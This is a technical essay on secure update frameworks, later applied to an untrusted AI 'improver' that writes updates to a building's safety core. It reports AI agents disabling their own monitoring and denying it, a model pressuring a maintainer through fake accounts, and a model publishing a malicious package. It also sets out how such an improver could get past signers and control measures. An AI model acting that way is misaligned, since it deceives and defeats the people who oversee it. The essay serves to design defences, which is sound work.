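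On a 25 MHz chip, checking an update took 1.8 seconds under ASSURED and 10.7 seconds with full TUF verification. Producing the result took another half a second. ASSURED is faster because the hub does TUF's checks, but this means the lock has to trust the hub. An intruder who controls the hub could send the lock an old release that the maker once signed, unless the conditions or an anti-rollback counter on the lock rule it out. The result proves only that the right bytes are present, not that the lock works. The argument that ASSURED meets its goals is informal.

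*PURE* (2019) extends a verified method of measuring a device's memory so that the device can prove that it has updated, reset or erased itself. Such methods detect unauthorised changes after they happen, whereas CASU prevents them. The IETF is also standardising how devices report the outcome of an update, and its *Protocol Action* records the approval of the document, "Secure Reporting of SUIT Update Status".

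### An installer that replaces itself

A new installer is the hardest update to install. If the power fails while the lock is overwriting its only copy of the installer, it has no working installer left to finish the update. A bad installer can also do lasting harm, because it controls which updates the lock accepts from then on, including the one meant to replace it.

| Design | The new installer crashes | Someone finds a security flaw | The maker approves a malicious installer |
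|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed first stage, with a replaceable installer | The first stage starts the old installer | The maker can fix the installer but not the first stage | It controls later updates but can't change the first stage |
| Two installers that replace each other in turn | The other one takes over | The maker fixes both, one after the other | It can replace the other one too |
| One permanent installer | Cannot happen | Nobody can fix it without replacing the chip | Cannot happen |

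A permanent installer suits CASU because its task is small. The installer uses one secret key and a few stored values, and it leaves the download to ordinary software so that an attacker on the network can't reach the trusted code directly. It can also avoid public-key signatures, which CASU's designers found impractical on their chip.

Verifying those signatures takes a lot of code. ASSURED added about 5,400 lines to a 959-line boot loader, roughly 80% of them for signature verification. Few makers would want to leave that much code, together with a TUF client, unchanged for the life of a door lock.

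Two alternating installers protect well against crashes and power cuts, since one complete copy always remains. But some mechanism has to detect that an installer has failed and start the other one. That mechanism is a first stage, so this arrangement is a version of the first design. Asokan and colleagues combine the two ideas. Code in ROM checks the boot loader, which contains the installer, and they recommend keeping a backup copy of the boot loader while updating it.

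For most devices, a small fixed first stage is the best choice. It should check the installer's signature and minimum version, count failed starts and choose a slot. Networking, manifests and decompression belong in the replaceable part. A formal proof is most valuable for the first stage, because that code is short and nobody can patch it later. Its signature algorithm has to last as long as the device, so the maker should consider including a post-quantum algorithm from the start.

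The lock can then change installers in these steps:

1. The old installer writes the new one to the spare slot and checks it there.
2. The first stage starts the new installer on trial and leaves the old one in place.
3. The new installer has to accept a properly signed test update, and reject one with a bad signature and another with an old version number.
4. The first stage checks the results itself and makes the change permanent only if all three are correct.

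The third step matters because a test that used only good updates would not catch an installer that accepts everything. An installer that rejects everything would seem secure, but the maker would be unable to replace it through an update.

A proof about the old installer covers its decision to accept the new one, but nothing the new one does afterwards. If the maker wants to keep the guarantee, the new installer needs its own proof, which somebody has to check before the lock installs the update. The trial can't replace that proof, because a malicious installer could behave correctly until the trial ended.

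## Which guarantees survive when an untrusted system proposes the updates

Suppose a company controls a building's doors with software that helps write its own updates. A small trusted core checks every command to the locks and blocks dangerous ones, such as an order to keep the doors shut during a fire. The core is at version 7. An improver, the untrusted component that proposes changes, has written version 8 and attached a note describing it as faster. Five engineers hold the targets keys, and any three can approve a new core. The update then passes through a repository, a client with a clock, an anti-rollback counter and an installer.

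TUF is designed to resist an attacker who starts outside the update system and has to compromise some part of it to get in. The improver is already inside, because its job is to submit new versions of the core. It may also know the core's weaknesses better than the engineers do.

The improver's other powers depend on which parts of the system it can reach. Controlling the repository gains it little, because TUF assumes that an attacker may do so. If it can set the clock, it can keep the building from detecting that the engineers have withdrawn a version. If it can write to the counter, it can block every core the engineers have signed. If it can alter the installer, it can bypass the signature checks. Designers should therefore decide early to keep the clock, counter and installer where the improver has no access. The engineers are harder to isolate, because they have to read what the improver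 sends them.

### Signing without judging

Both further assumptions in TUF's 2010 threat model are a problem here. Under Samuel and colleagues' definition of key compromise, an engineer who approves whatever the improver submits has given it a key, and three such engineers have given it control of the targets role. If a server adds the snapshot and timestamp signatures automatically, the improver can then install any software without stealing a key.

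Few engineers would sign whatever they were given, but the untrusted system can keep proposing updates and needs only one harmful file to be signed.

The other assumption is that the project's internal processes for managing its code are secure. At an ordinary company, those processes involve the developers, their reviews and the build server, and the assumption holds unless something goes wrong. Here, the untrusted system that proposes updates is one of those processes, so the assumption is false from the start.

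This matters even if the improver isn't malicious. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two agents that treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. A new core could similarly lose a safety check during an ordinary clean-up, and the release note might not mention it.

An untrusted system that proposes updates might also try to manipulate the people who sign them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that a model under test submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Human attackers have done this too. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) cites the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools, as a case where signatures gave no protection because the attacker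 had manipulated the person holding the key.

### The guarantees compared

The table assumes that the improver can write any core and send it to the engineers with any explanation, but has no keys and can't touch the clock, counter or installer.

| Guarantee | What it assumed about the author | Does it still hold? | What the builder must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The signers have good reason to trust the author | Only as proof of which file they approved | Signers who judge the file for themselves |
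| Role separation | The author can't obtain every approval an update needs | Yes, if proposing and approving are separate roles | An approval that never follows automatically from a proposal |
| Thresholds | The author can't mislead several signers at once | Weakly | Signers who rely on different evidence |
| Freshness | The author's newest version is the safest | For the engineers' decisions, not for the software | A safe way to stay on version 7 |
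| Rollback protection | Later versions keep earlier fixes | Against old files, but not against old flaws in new files | A delay before raising the counter, and a rescue image |
| Consistent sets | The author meant the files to work safely together | Only as proof that someone published them together | Review of the whole set |
| Key rotation | The author can't change trusted keys through an ordinary update | Only if the root file is outside the core | Root signatures for any change to the update client |
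| Verified installation | The new software won't sabotage the next update | For the current update only | An installer that the core can't change |

### What signatures and separate roles still provide

A signature still ties the engineers' approval to one exact file. The improver can't show them a harmless version 8 and then install a different file, because the hashes wouldn't match. However, the signature doesn't show whether the approved file is safe.

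A package in a public repository can be authentic and still be malicious. During a security exercise, an Anthropic model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). PyPI's long-planned use of TUF would not have prevented this. Under PEP 458, PyPI would have signed the package with its online keys, as it would any other upload, and every client would have correctly verified it. Requiring developers to sign their own packages would not have helped either, because the model was the package's developer and could have signed it.

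Role separation transfers better, and Uptane offers a good pattern for it. The improver can safely take the place of the Director, which chooses among approved images but can't add one. It can then ask the building to install any core the engineers have approved with their offline keys, but it can't approve a core itself. Release counters prevent it from replacing the installed core with an older one.

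The Update Framework's specification lets a client use several repositories but leaves the application to decide what it means when they agree or differ, so a builder who uses plain TUF has to write that logic. Uptane's standard also allows multi-role delegations, which the company could use to require signatures from both a developers' role and a reviewers' role. The improver then couldn't approve a core by itself, even if it held every developer's key.

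The arrangement still depends on Uptane's assumption that nobody compromises both repositories. If a proposal convinces the people who run both repositories, it has the same effect as breaking into both, but the server logs will show no intrusion.

### One persuasive proposal, five signers

Under the same 3-of-5 rule, suppose 5% is now the chance that any one engineer approves a given harmful proposal. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three approve it is about 0.12%.

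But all five engineers read the same code and the same explanation, both written by the improver. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a harmful proposal is good enough to mislead all of them. The risk becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1%, some eighteen times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so adding signers hardly helps:

| Signing rule | Independent mistakes only | With a 2% common cause |
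|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 5% | 6.9% |
| 3 of 5 engineers | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 5 of 9 engineers | 0.003% | 2.0% |
| 2 of 3 developers and 2 of 3 reviewers | 0.005% | 2.0% |

An untrusted system that proposes updates can do more harm than an accident that exposes all five signing keys at once, because it writes the proposals and may learn from each rejection what convinces the engineers.

The improver can also submit often. If it sent one harmful proposal a week and each had an independent 2.1% chance of approval, the chance that at least one got through within a year would be about 67%. With one a quarter, it would be about 8%. Limiting how often the improver may propose a new core takes little effort and reduces this risk more than four extra keyholders would. If the engineers catch a harmful proposal, they could also stop accepting further proposals until they understand it.

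The 2% figure for the common cause is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one. The best available evidence comes from AI reviewers, which a company might well use alongside or instead of its engineers to keep up with the volume. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their mistakes were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence.

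Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. However many such judges a company adds, n can't rise above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The human annotators' errors were much less correlated, though not independent.

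A correlation of that size would remove most of the benefit of a threshold. Suppose five reviewers each had a 5% chance of approving a harmful core, and their mistakes were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges. Under a standard model of correlated votes (the beta-binomial), a 3-of-5 rule would still approve the core about 3.5% of the time, which is not much better than the 5% for a single reviewer.

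Kohli's numbers don't carry over directly to code review, because the judges were assessing sentences and Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagreed. On the other hand, nobody was trying to fool those judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached a similar result with a different panel, whose ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Using different models therefore helps somewhat, but a company gains very little by using five copies of one model.

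An author's explanation can mislead even a reviewer whose only job is to catch bad behaviour. After the PyPI incident, Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught it. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed it, because the reasoning led it to classify the setting as a simulation. Another type, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this sort of behaviour.

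The engineers who sign updates to the building's core should each examine different evidence. One could read the code without seeing the improver's note, and another could test the core on separate equipment with tests that the improver has never seen. They should also avoid sharing tools that the improver wrote or can change, because one alteration to a shared program for comparing versions can mislead all five engineers.

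### When the newer version is the dangerous one

TUF's threat model counts keeping a client off the newest version as a successful attack. This makes sense when the author is trustworthy, because most updates fix something and old flaws become public. When an untrusted system writes the updates, version 8 may itself be the attack, and keeping a building on version 7 may be the right thing to do.

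Freshness is still useful if "up to date" refers to the engineers' latest decision instead of the improver's latest version. TUF supports this without any change. While the engineers consider version 8, their targets file still lists version 7, and the timestamp role keeps signing fresh statements that nothing has changed. The client can confirm every day that version 7 is still the approved core. If the engineers approve version 8 and later withdraw it, the short expiry dates on those statements limit how long an attacker can hide the withdrawal.

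When its metadata expires, the client should raise an alarm and leave version 7 running. If the core stopped running at expiry, the improver could switch off the building's safety layer by blocking a download. If the building instead installed the newest file it could find, the improver could force an update in the same way.

Deciding whether to wait means comparing two risks. Suppose the engineers estimate a 2% chance that version 8 is harmful and a 0.5% chance per month that someone exploits a flaw in version 7. If both outcomes would be equally bad, another month of review is worthwhile only if it brings the first risk below 1.5%. After a few months, the engineers will probably have found most of the problems they are going to find, and waiting longer just adds risk.

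If attackers already know about a flaw in version 7, the engineers would be under pressure to approve version 8 quickly, and with good reason. An improver could exploit that pressure by finding a real flaw in version 7, reporting it accurately, and offering a version 8 that fixes the flaw but also contains something harmful. It would be safer for the engineers to write a minimal fix for version 7 themselves and review the rest of version 8 at the normal pace. That requires engineers who can still modify the core without the improver's help, a skill the company could easily lose if the improver has written every version for years.

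The company could run version 8 in one wing for a month before installing it throughout the building. This would limit how many users a bad update affects, which The Update Framework's specification says is the best anyone can do once an adversary has enough keys. The trial would catch a core that fails by accident, but a core designed to do harm might wait until it was running everywhere.

### The counter can make harm permanent

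Rollback protection provides one important guarantee even against the improver. An improver that has learned to exploit a hole in version 5 of the core can't bring that version back, even by persuading someone to sign it, because the counter check rejects any image whose security version is too low, regardless of its signatures.

The untrusted system can still reintroduce an old vulnerability in a new version. Version 8 could contain the same faulty check as version 5, and the counter would accept it because it compares only version numbers. The guarantee that later versions keep earlier fixes always came from the author. To replace that guarantee, the engineers need a test for every flaw they have fixed, and they need to run all the tests on each proposed update.

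The counter that stops an attacker from restoring an old core also stops the engineers from restoring one after they approve a bad update. Suppose version 7 has security version 3 and version 8 has security version 4. Version 8 runs well for a fortnight, and the building raises its stored minimum to 4. A month later, the engineers discover that version 8 doesn't respond to the fire alarm in one wing. They want to return to version 7, but the building won't start it because its security version is below the minimum.

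One precaution is to raise the counter later, and only on a signed order from the engineers. But a long delay is dangerous if version 8 fixes a serious flaw in version 7. If version 8 only makes the core faster, there is no reason to raise the counter at all.

Someone therefore has to decide whether version 8 is a security fix, and it shouldn't be the improver. If the improver raised the security version with every proposal, citing a plausible flaw each time, every earlier core would become unusable within days of being replaced. On a chip with 32 fuses, it would also use up the counter after 32 proposals. Signers should check the security version separately from the code and leave it unchanged by default.

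A delay also can't expose a core that behaves well until the counter rises. For that case, the engineers should prepare a rescue image before they give the order. It is version 7 with their own fix for any flaw that version 8 corrected, signed with security version 4. Without the fix, anyone who obtains a copy could use the signed image for a rollback attack. Even with the fix, the engineers should keep the image offline, and they should start it once on spare equipment to confirm that it works.

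### Changes spread over several files

The snapshot file proves that a set of files was on the repository at the same time. In an ordinary project, this also suggests that the set is safe to run, because the developers presumably tested it. But an untrusted system that proposes updates could deliberately publish a harmful set, and each file in it might look harmless.

Suppose version 8 of the core adds a setting for how many seconds to wait after a fire alarm before unlocking the doors, in case the alarm is a brief fault. The default is zero, so the engineers see no change in behaviour and approve it. Two months later, the improver proposes a new settings file with forty small changes, one of which sets the wait to 600 seconds. The people who review settings may not know what this setting does, and the people who reviewed the core have moved on to other work.

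TUF will deliver both files intact, and its protection against mix-and-match attacks will ensure that the building gets them together. To catch an unsafe combination, the engineers have to approve the complete set that will run, including settings. They should also compare each proposal with the last set that people examined in full. If they compare it only with the previous version, a long series of small changes could add up to a large change that nobody has reviewed as a whole.

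### New keys inside an ordinary update

To get its own keys into a new root file, an untrusted system has to convince enough of the current root keyholders to sign it. It might present the change as routine, for example as a move to quantum-resistant signatures. Root keyholders can guard against this by building each root file from scratch and confirming in person who holds every new key. This is practical because they rarely sign.

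However, the improver could gain control more easily if the update client is part of the core. Version 8 of the core could then include a new client with a different root file. Three targets keyholders would approve it as an ordinary update, and no root keyholder would see it. After the restart, the building would trust the improver's keys for everything.

Root keyholders can normally replace every other role's stolen keys, but not if an update signed with the targets keys can replace the root file. The company can avoid this by keeping the client and its root file outside the core, in a part that ordinary updates can't overwrite. If that isn't possible, any version of the core that changes the client or the root file should also need a threshold of root signatures.

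### Repairing a core that has gone bad

A verified installer's guarantee holds for the update from version 7 to version 8. Whether it holds for the next update depends on what version 8 can do to the installer.

Samuel and colleagues noted in their discussion of related work that a future update could return a system that has installed malicious software to a secure state, provided that the software is isolated well enough that the attacker can't interfere with later updates. They gave the example of browsers that install extensions without special privileges, so that a malicious extension can't harm the rest of the machine.

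A browser extension meets that condition easily, because it has few privileges. A trusted core is much less likely to meet it, because it supervises the rest of the system and so tends to have access to all of it, including whatever fetches and installs updates. A harmful version 8 can stay in place without defeating any cryptography. It can drop the network connection whenever the client requests version 9, set the clock back so that old metadata never expires, and hide the client's warnings.

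The builder can restore the isolation by putting the updater underneath the core. A small fixed first stage, of the kind that suits most devices, would check signatures and the counter before starting any core. It would need its own storage, its own source of time, and a way to receive images without going through the core, such as a socket in a locked cupboard. The core would then relate to the first stage much as an extension does to a browser, and the engineers could always replace it.

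This is less convenient, because somebody has to walk to the cupboard. It also moves the deepest trust from the core to the first stage. If the improver may propose changes to the first stage too, a harmful change could block its own replacement. There has to be some part that the improver can't propose to change, and it should be small enough for people to check completely.

Even a successful repair replaces only the software. While version 8 was running, it could have opened doors, copied access codes or altered the records of who entered. The engineers would have to treat everything the core could reach as suspect, change the codes and restore the records from a copy the core couldn't alter.

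### If the danger is in the content, why bother?

A sceptic could reasonably object that these guarantees don't address the danger, which lies in what version 8 does. TUF doesn't check what an update does, and Uptane's standard explicitly puts malware inside a trusted package out of scope. On this view, the company should focus on examining proposals and use the cheapest delivery method.

As the sceptic says, no arrangement of keys will make a harmful core safe. But a review decides whether one particular file is acceptable, and something has to enforce that decision in the building. Without an update framework, the improver could install version 8 after the engineers had rejected it. It could submit one file for review and deliver another, or wait until the engineers had approved a good version 9 and then restore a flawed version 6. It could also pair an approved core with settings that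 nobody had reviewed. Each of these would get around even a perfect review. The framework stops all of them if the improver can't reach the keys, the counter or the installer, so the improver can then succeed only by persuading the people who sign.

The PyPI incident shows how the two kinds of protection address different parts of the problem. Anthropic reported that PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, based on a judgement about its content. But removing a package from the main server doesn't remove it from a mirror that someone else controls. A client that accepts old metadata could keep installing the package from that mirror for months, whereas a client that requires a fresh timestamp would soon stop.

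The objection does have merit when it comes to priorities. Once a company has a working 3-of-5 rule, moving to 5 of 9 would lower the risk in the earlier example from 2.1% to 2.0%, and four more people would have to look after keys. Halving the chance that a proposal misleads everyone, from 2% to 1%, would lower the risk to 1.1%.

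## Requiring evidence about what an update does

Under the signing rules described so far, the engineers judge version 8 of the core from code and explanations that the improver wrote. They would depend less on its honesty if it also had to supply evidence they could check themselves. A rebuild can show that the software came from the source code they reviewed. A supervised trial can limit the damage a bad version does while it runs. A formal proof can establish, before the software runs, that it obeys a stated rule.

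### Matching the software to its source code

Engineers review source code, but the building runs a binary, the machine code a compiler produces from that source. An improver that controlled the build server could show the engineers clean source and ship a binary containing extra code.

The in-toto framework records how a piece of software was made. According to CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto security self-assessment*, the project's owner writes a layout that defines the steps, who may perform each one and how files pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record of it. For the core, the layout could require that the files entering the build match the files leaving the review, so the check would fail if someone swapped a file in between. According to in-toto's *Getting started*, owners write these rules themselves, so a careless layout protects very little.

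A hacked build server can still sign a false record. To catch it, someone else has to compile the same source and compare the results. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same bytes. Ordinary builds are often not reproducible because details such as the time or the machine affect the output.

*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias et al., 2017) proposed that a group of independent servers rebuild every release and jointly sign it only if enough of them reproduce the developers' binary. Clients check that one signature instead of rebuilding the release themselves, which can be slow. Compiling the Tor Browser, for example, took 32 hours on a laptop of the time. A company that keeps its source code secret can show it to the servers' operators under a confidentiality agreement.

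In tests on Debian packages, each server needed about five minutes per release on average and spent nearly all of that time on the rebuild. Perl took 28 minutes, but 90% of the packages in a random sample took less than three. Nikitin and colleagues estimated that a server costing $10 a month could keep up with Debian's security updates, about eight packages a day.

Getting identical results was harder. Of the 127 packages rebuilt, 20 did not match the hash Debian had published, including 8 of the 27 that every Debian system requires. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since a small difference in the build environment can also cause one. But a client that rejected every mismatch would have refused about one package in six. A company with a single small core can control its build tools much more tightly, and should do so before it enforces the rule.

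The design assumes that the rebuilders use a trustworthy compiler. If the improver can alter the compiler they all share, it can put the same backdoor in every rebuild, and the hashes will still match. The company should therefore get its compiler from another source and keep the improver from altering it.

Hof and Carle (2017) point out in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* that even a perfect rebuild exposes only a backdoor that exists solely in the binary, and that someone has to investigate the code to find one in the source. Nikitin and colleagues concede that honest, competent developers may miss a backdoor disguised as a bug. The improver writes the source, so it doesn't need to tamper with the build. Rebuilding is still worth the few minutes it takes, because it forces any harm into the source code, where human review or proofs might catch it.

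### Running the new version under supervision

In the 1990s, many factories kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described Simplex, a design for replacing such software while the plant is running.

The standard safeguard was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues noticed that this makes upgrades either useless or dangerous. Upgrading one of three computers has no effect, because the other two outvote it. Upgrading two puts the new program in control of the plant, along with any bugs it has.

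Simplex checks each program against a set of rules instead of comparing it with the other programs, so the programs may disagree about the best way to run the plant. One computer, the leader, controls the plant, and the others check that the plant stays within safe limits. If most of the monitoring computers find that the leader has broken a rule, one of them replaces it. Once the violation becomes detectable, this takes at most twice the longest sampling interval of any of the computers. If the slowest one checks the building's doors every half second, a new leader takes over within a second.

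A replacement goes through four stages:

1. The system starts the new program next to the old one.
2. It gives the new program live data and monitors its output, but doesn't use that output.
3. It waits for the output to settle.
4. It switches the old program off and the new one on.

Where a failure could be dangerous, the design adds a safety unit, a trusted controller that can take over. The new program can communicate with the outside only through this unit. The unit can also get priority on the processor, so the new program can't disable it by using up all the computing time.

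In one demonstration, a computer balanced an upside-down pendulum while the audience inserted any bugs they liked into the control program. Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. A version with three computers also withstood an attacker with full privileges on one of them. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a machine that deposits thin films during chip manufacturing.

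In the building, version 7 could act as the safety unit while version 8 runs the doors. If version 8 ordered the doors to stay shut during a fire, version 7 would override the order. A harmful core could wait for an ordinary trial to end before causing harm, but under permanent supervision it would gain nothing by waiting if the supervisor can recognise the harm and has time to act.

Sha and colleagues divide a plant's states into operational ones, mishaps that cause damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. Supervision works when the plant spends long enough in a hazardous state for the safety unit to take over. A fire exit that stays locked for one second after the alarm is in such a state. But sending an access code to a stranger is already a mishap, and the safety unit cannot retrieve the code by taking over from version 8. Either the supervisor has to check such output before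 it leaves the building, or version 8 should not have access to the codes.

If version 7 supervises version 8 forever, version 7 is still the trusted core, and the company will eventually need to replace it too. Supervision can reduce this problem without solving it, because a supervisor that enforces a handful of rules needs far less code than a core that runs the building.

### A proof that comes with the code

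Proof-carrying code lets a computer accept a program from an untrusted author. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, and the author must supply a formal proof that the program obeys it. Finding the proof may take great effort, but checking it is mechanical. This suits updates from untrusted sources, because the source does the hard work and a persuasive explanation can't substitute for a valid proof.

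*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) works through a small example. An operating system keeps a table with one entry for each running program. Each entry has a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A program may read both parts of its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. It may not read or change anything else in the table.

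Write R(a) for "address a is safe to read", W(a) for "address a is safe to write" and M(a) for the value stored at a. The system starts the program with the tag's address in a register called r0, and promises that

R(r0) ∧ R(r0 + 8) ∧ (M(r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ W(r0 + 8)).

The submitted program adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it. A tool on the receiving computer works backwards from the last line and calculates what must be true before each line runs:

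| Line | Instruction | What must be true beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set r1 to r0 + 8 | R(r0 + 8), R(r0 + 8 − 8), and M(r0 + 8 − 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ W(r0 + 8) |
| 2 | Load the data word at r0 + 8 into r0 | R(r0 + 8), R(r1 − 8), and M(r1 − 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ W(r1) |
| 3 | Load the tag at r1 − 8 into r2 | R(r1 − 8), and M(r1 − 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ W(r1) |
| 4 | Add 1 to r0 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ W(r1) |
| 5 | If r2 is 0, go to line 7 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ W(r1) |
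| 6 | Store r0 at address r1 | W(r1) |
| 7 | Stop | Nothing |

Each load adds a condition that the address is readable, and each store adds a condition that it is writable. When a line gives a register a new value, the tool substitutes that value into the conditions below it. The author must prove that the first row, the proof obligation, follows from the system's promise for every possible value of r0 and every state of memory.

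The promise includes the first condition, R(r0 + 8). The second condition simplifies to R(r0), since r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0, and the third is the last part of the promise. The cancellation needs a justification because a 64-bit register wraps around to zero when a number gets too large. It holds here because the system also promises that r0 starts with a valid 64-bit value.

If the author leaves out line 5, the program always writes, and the obligation includes W(r0 + 8) without a condition. The system guarantees this only when the tag isn't zero, so no valid proof exists, and the checker will reject anything the author sends.

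The checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds to check this proof on a workstation of the time. The receiving computer calculates the obligation from the machine code, so an attacker who alters the program will usually change the obligation, and the old proof will no longer prove it. If someone alters both and they still pass the check, the new program is also safe.

Necula and Lee also wrote four programs that select network packets, the longest with 47 instructions. Checking a proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. The programs then ran without further safety checks, about ten times faster than equivalents for the widely used BSD Packet Filter. For one of them, the time saved made up for the time spent on the proof after 1,200 packets, or about a second of traffic.

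Larger programs are harder to prove things about. If a program contains a loop, the author also has to state a condition that stays true on every pass. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula doubted that this approach would scale to programs of realistic size and expected more from compilers that produce a proof along with the code. An author can also make a proof easier by adding a check to the program, such as a test that a number is within its limit. The check slows the program slightly, which is usually acceptable in a trusted core.

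A proof that an old core met the old policy stays valid forever, so proofs can't replace freshness or rollback checks. But if the engineers add a rule to the policy each time they discover a flaw, the improver can't bring that flaw back in a new version.

### An acceptance procedure for version 8

These kinds of evidence work best together with the signatures and version checks described earlier. Suppose the engineers' safety policy includes this rule:

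*When the fire alarm sounds, the core orders every exit to unlock within 10 seconds, whatever the settings file contains.*

Version 8 would then go through these steps:

1. The improver submits the source code, the settings and a proof that the core obeys the policy.
2. At least two build machines that the improver can't reach compile the core and sign the resulting hashes.
3. An evidence checker, on a machine of its own, confirms that the hashes match, calculates the proof obligations and checks the proof. It also runs the tests for every flaw the engineers have fixed. If everything passes, it signs the hashes of the core and the settings, together with the version number of the policy it used.
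4. The engineers review whatever the policy doesn't cover, and three of the five sign the same hashes.
5. The building's client checks version numbers and expiry dates as usual. A multi-role delegation makes it require the evidence checker's signature as well as the engineers'.
6. The first stage installs version 8 in the spare slot and starts it beside version 7. At first the building ignores version 8's commands. Later version 8 runs the doors under version 7's supervision.
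7. If version 8 fixes a security flaw, the engineers prepare a rescue image and then sign an order to raise the counter.

The delegation in step 5 is essential, because under a single shared threshold three engineers could approve a core without the evidence checker.

The evidence checker signs automatically, so its key has to be online. An attacker who steals the key can skip the evidence check but still needs three engineers to sign. The client could instead check the proof itself, as in Necula and Lee's design, which removes the need for the checker's key. That is safer if the proof is small, but it adds code to the part of the system that must never fail.

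If the proof covers the source code instead of the binary, the rebuild in step 2 connects the proof to the software that runs, and the company also has to trust the compiler.

One of two proposals is a good change that makes the core look up access codes faster. The other is the harmful fire-delay setting from the last section, which looked harmless because its default was zero, until a later settings file changed it to 600 seconds.

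| Step | Faster lookup | Fire-delay setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | The hashes match | The hashes match |
| Proof | The checker accepts it and signs | No valid proof exists, so the checker doesn't sign |
| Engineers | Three sign | Three may sign if the improver misleads them |
| Client | Finds both approvals | Refuses the core, because one approval is missing |
| Trial | Version 8 agrees with version 7 for a fortnight, then takes over under supervision | Never starts |
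| Counter | Stays the same, because version 8 fixes no security flaw | Stays the same |

The harmful core fails because the rule covers every possible settings file, not just the one that arrives with version 8. Suppose the file format allows a delay of anywhere from 0 to 3,600 seconds. The improver would have to prove that every allowed delay is at most 10 seconds, which is false because the format allows a delay of 600 seconds.

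The improver could instead make the core wait for the smaller of w and 10 seconds. That is easy to prove safe, because min(w, 10) ≤ 10 for every w, but it also removes the harm.

### Harm that the evidence misses

A proof covers only the rules that someone wrote down. A core that left every door unlocked all day would still obey the fire rule, so the engineers would need another rule that keeps doors locked to anyone without a valid code. A core could obey both rules and still send the list of codes to an outsider.

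This weakness matters more with a hostile author than with a careless one. In the earlier example, a harmful proposal had a 2.1% chance of getting past the engineers. If the policy covers four-fifths of the ways a core could do harm, and accidental faults are spread evenly among them, the risk falls to about 0.4%. But an improver that intends harm will choose something from the uncovered fifth, so the risk stays at 2.1%. The engineers should therefore spend most of their review on behaviour that the policy doesn't mention. They should also prevent the improver from changing the policy, because deleting one rule can do as much damage as signing a bad core.

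The checker may also have bugs that let forged proofs through, as Cai and colleagues found in Linux. A good proof format makes a second checker easy to write. Necula and Lee considered their checking rules simple enough that any programmer who distrusted the published checker could write another. The company could run two checkers by different authors and require both to accept the proof.

Proofs about software also depend on a simplified description of the hardware. Necula and Lee's model of the processor leaves out its caches, timing and interrupts, so a proof based on it can't rule out that a program leaks secrets through its running time. A proof that the core sends a door the command to unlock also doesn't show that the bolt will move.

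Supervised trials have a similar limit. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a machine responds, so its original safety controller may no longer work. The company still has to test the locks, and a fire exit should open by hand even if all the software fails.

### Replacing the checker itself

The company will eventually want a better evidence checker, perhaps because the proofs have become too long for the old one to process. Replacing the checker is the most dangerous update, since a faulty checker could approve every harmful core that follows.

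The theorem prover Milawa upgrades itself through a chain of checkers. The trusted checker A verifies B, B verifies C, and so on. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how this works. Milawa starts with a simple checker that accepts only fully detailed proofs. A user can replace it by proving what they call a fidelity claim, which is roughly

If the new checker accepts something as a proof of a formula, then the original checker accepts some proof of the same formula, possibly a different one.

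The current checker has to accept the proof of this claim before the switch can happen, so no one has to trust the author of the new checker. In the building, even the improver could write it.

Each new checker accepts shorter proofs because it can take larger steps. The second one added 26 shortcuts, and proving it faithful took 1.7 GB of files. The eleventh can apply whole proof strategies in a single step. Davis and Myreen measured the effect on one moderately difficult theorem:

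| Checker | Size of the proof (millions of memory cells) | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too large to build with 25 GB of memory | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8 hours 44 minutes |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 2 minutes 43 seconds |

Every fidelity claim refers to the original checker rather than the previous one, so successive upgrades can't gradually loosen the standard, as many small changes to a core might.

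The claim does not show that the new checker is useful. As Davis and Myreen note, a checker that rejected every proof would be safe to install. In the building, it would block all later repairs. Before switching, the company should run the new checker on proofs that it ought to accept, and keep the old checker available.

The chain also depends entirely on its first link, Milawa's 1,700-line kernel. Davis and Myreen used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that the kernel can accept only true statements. Their proof also covers the 8,200 machine instructions of the system that runs the kernel. It still assumes that HOL4, a small start-up program, the input and output routines and the processor work correctly.

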